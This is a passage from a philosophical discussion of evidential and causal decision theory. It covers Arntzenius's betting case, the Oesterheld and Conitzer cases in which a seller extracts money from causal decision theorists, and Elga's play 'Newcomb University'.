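A better defence of EDT appears in the discussion of Frank Arntzenius's betting case. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games, and you must bet on one of the two teams. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win. If he says you will win, EDT prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and if he says you will lose, it prefers losing $1 to losing $2. An EDT agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while someone who always bet on the Yankees would gain an average of 70 cents.

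Being told that you will win is much like hearing Omega's announcement, since you learn only that your bet matches the result. Wells accepts Ahmed and Huw Price's reply to this case. Before the predictor speaks, EDT recommends the Yankees. After he speaks, it recommends the Red Sox, and among people who have heard the same thing, those who back the Red Sox do better. EDT recommends the bet with the better expected return at both times. The same is true of the envelope case, where EDT recommends being a taker before the visit and refusing afterwards.

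This means EDT doesn't contradict itself at any one time, but the change of mind is still odd. Seeing rain is no reason to drop a plan to take an umbrella if it rains. The EDT agent's earlier preference was about what to do if Omega came and made his announcement. Now that he has, she no longer wants to do what she preferred.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, object less to changes like this when some event separates the two points of view. With transparent boxes, an EDT agent would commit to one-boxing before she looks, since the commitment is evidence that a million is there. Once she has seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, and she takes both boxes. Omega's visit does the opposite by making her choice evidence about the envelope when it wasn't before.

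CDT's advice also changes. Before the forecast, a CDT agent would pay up to $979,000 to bind herself to one-boxing if the predictor is 99% accurate. If she hasn't bound herself, she takes both boxes after the forecast. So a causal theorist can't treat a change of mind as a decisive fault in EDT. A policy reasoner can, since she does what she would have bound herself to do, but the drawback of this consistency is that she has to agree with Fred.

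### Two offers that cost a causal theorist money

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a case in which CDT does worse than walking away. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and you know all this.

Whichever box you buy has a 25% chance of holding $3, so you lose 25 cents on average. An EDT agent therefore keeps her dollar. But a CDT agent uses the probabilities she had before taking her own choice into account. If the seller predicted that she would buy one box, the other is full, and if he predicted that she would buy neither, both are full. The two boxes' probabilities of being full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a 50% chance or better. Buying that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = 50 cents, so she buys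 it.

In their other case, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The CDT agent knows that she would buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays. The agent loses 20 cents for certain, when she could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

The reply about unequal opportunities is less useful here. A two-boxer with an empty box never had a chance of a million, but the buyer could have kept her dollar. A causalist can point out that people who decline have usually turned down two full boxes, though they paid nothing.

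Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several other replies.

- The buyer might be impossible to predict, perhaps because she tosses a coin. But a seller who does only slightly better than chance can still profit by adjusting the prize, and standard CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing a box.
- The case might lie outside what CDT is for, as driving underwater lies outside what a car is for. That is an awkward thing to say about a case so close to Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's strengths.
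- The buyer might accept only ratifiable choices. None of the three passes the test, because expecting to buy one box makes the other look better, and expecting to buy neither makes both look full.
- She might choose a policy on Monday and keep to it. This saves the 20 cents, but it doesn't help when there is only one decision to make.
- She might keep several sets of probabilities in mind and judge each option by the least favourable. She would then buy nothing, and she could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

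The last reply looks the most promising, though it means giving up the single set of probabilities in CDT's usual formula. These cases are a problem for standard CDT as a general theory, but they don't count against taking the £10, because the taker's best option doesn't shift with what she expects to do, whereas the buyer's does, as in Death in Damascus.

*Newcomb University* (Elga, 2020), a short play, gives a reason for caution about rejecting both theories because both can be made to look foolish. Professor Causey keeps putting his finger in electrical outlets that have predicted whether he would. He gets a shock every time, but if an outlet has predicted that he will touch it, he would get a worse one by holding back. Professor Evidentia wants to give a visitor a painful shock, because a device would have given the visitor twenty shocks last week if it had predicted that she wouldn't.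 When the visitor tries to say what happened last week, Evidentia covers her ears.

Both professors seem absurd, but Elga points out that their decisions have the same structure, so it is hard to condemn one on the basis of a theory that also condemns the other. He suspects that irrelevant details mislead us in at least one of the cases, for example if we can't quite believe that the outlets are special. The envelope and the termite letter also share a structure, yet refusing £10 seems prudent and paying $1,000 seems gullible. Anyone who refuses the £10 but wouldn't pay the predictor needs to find a relevant difference between the two cases.
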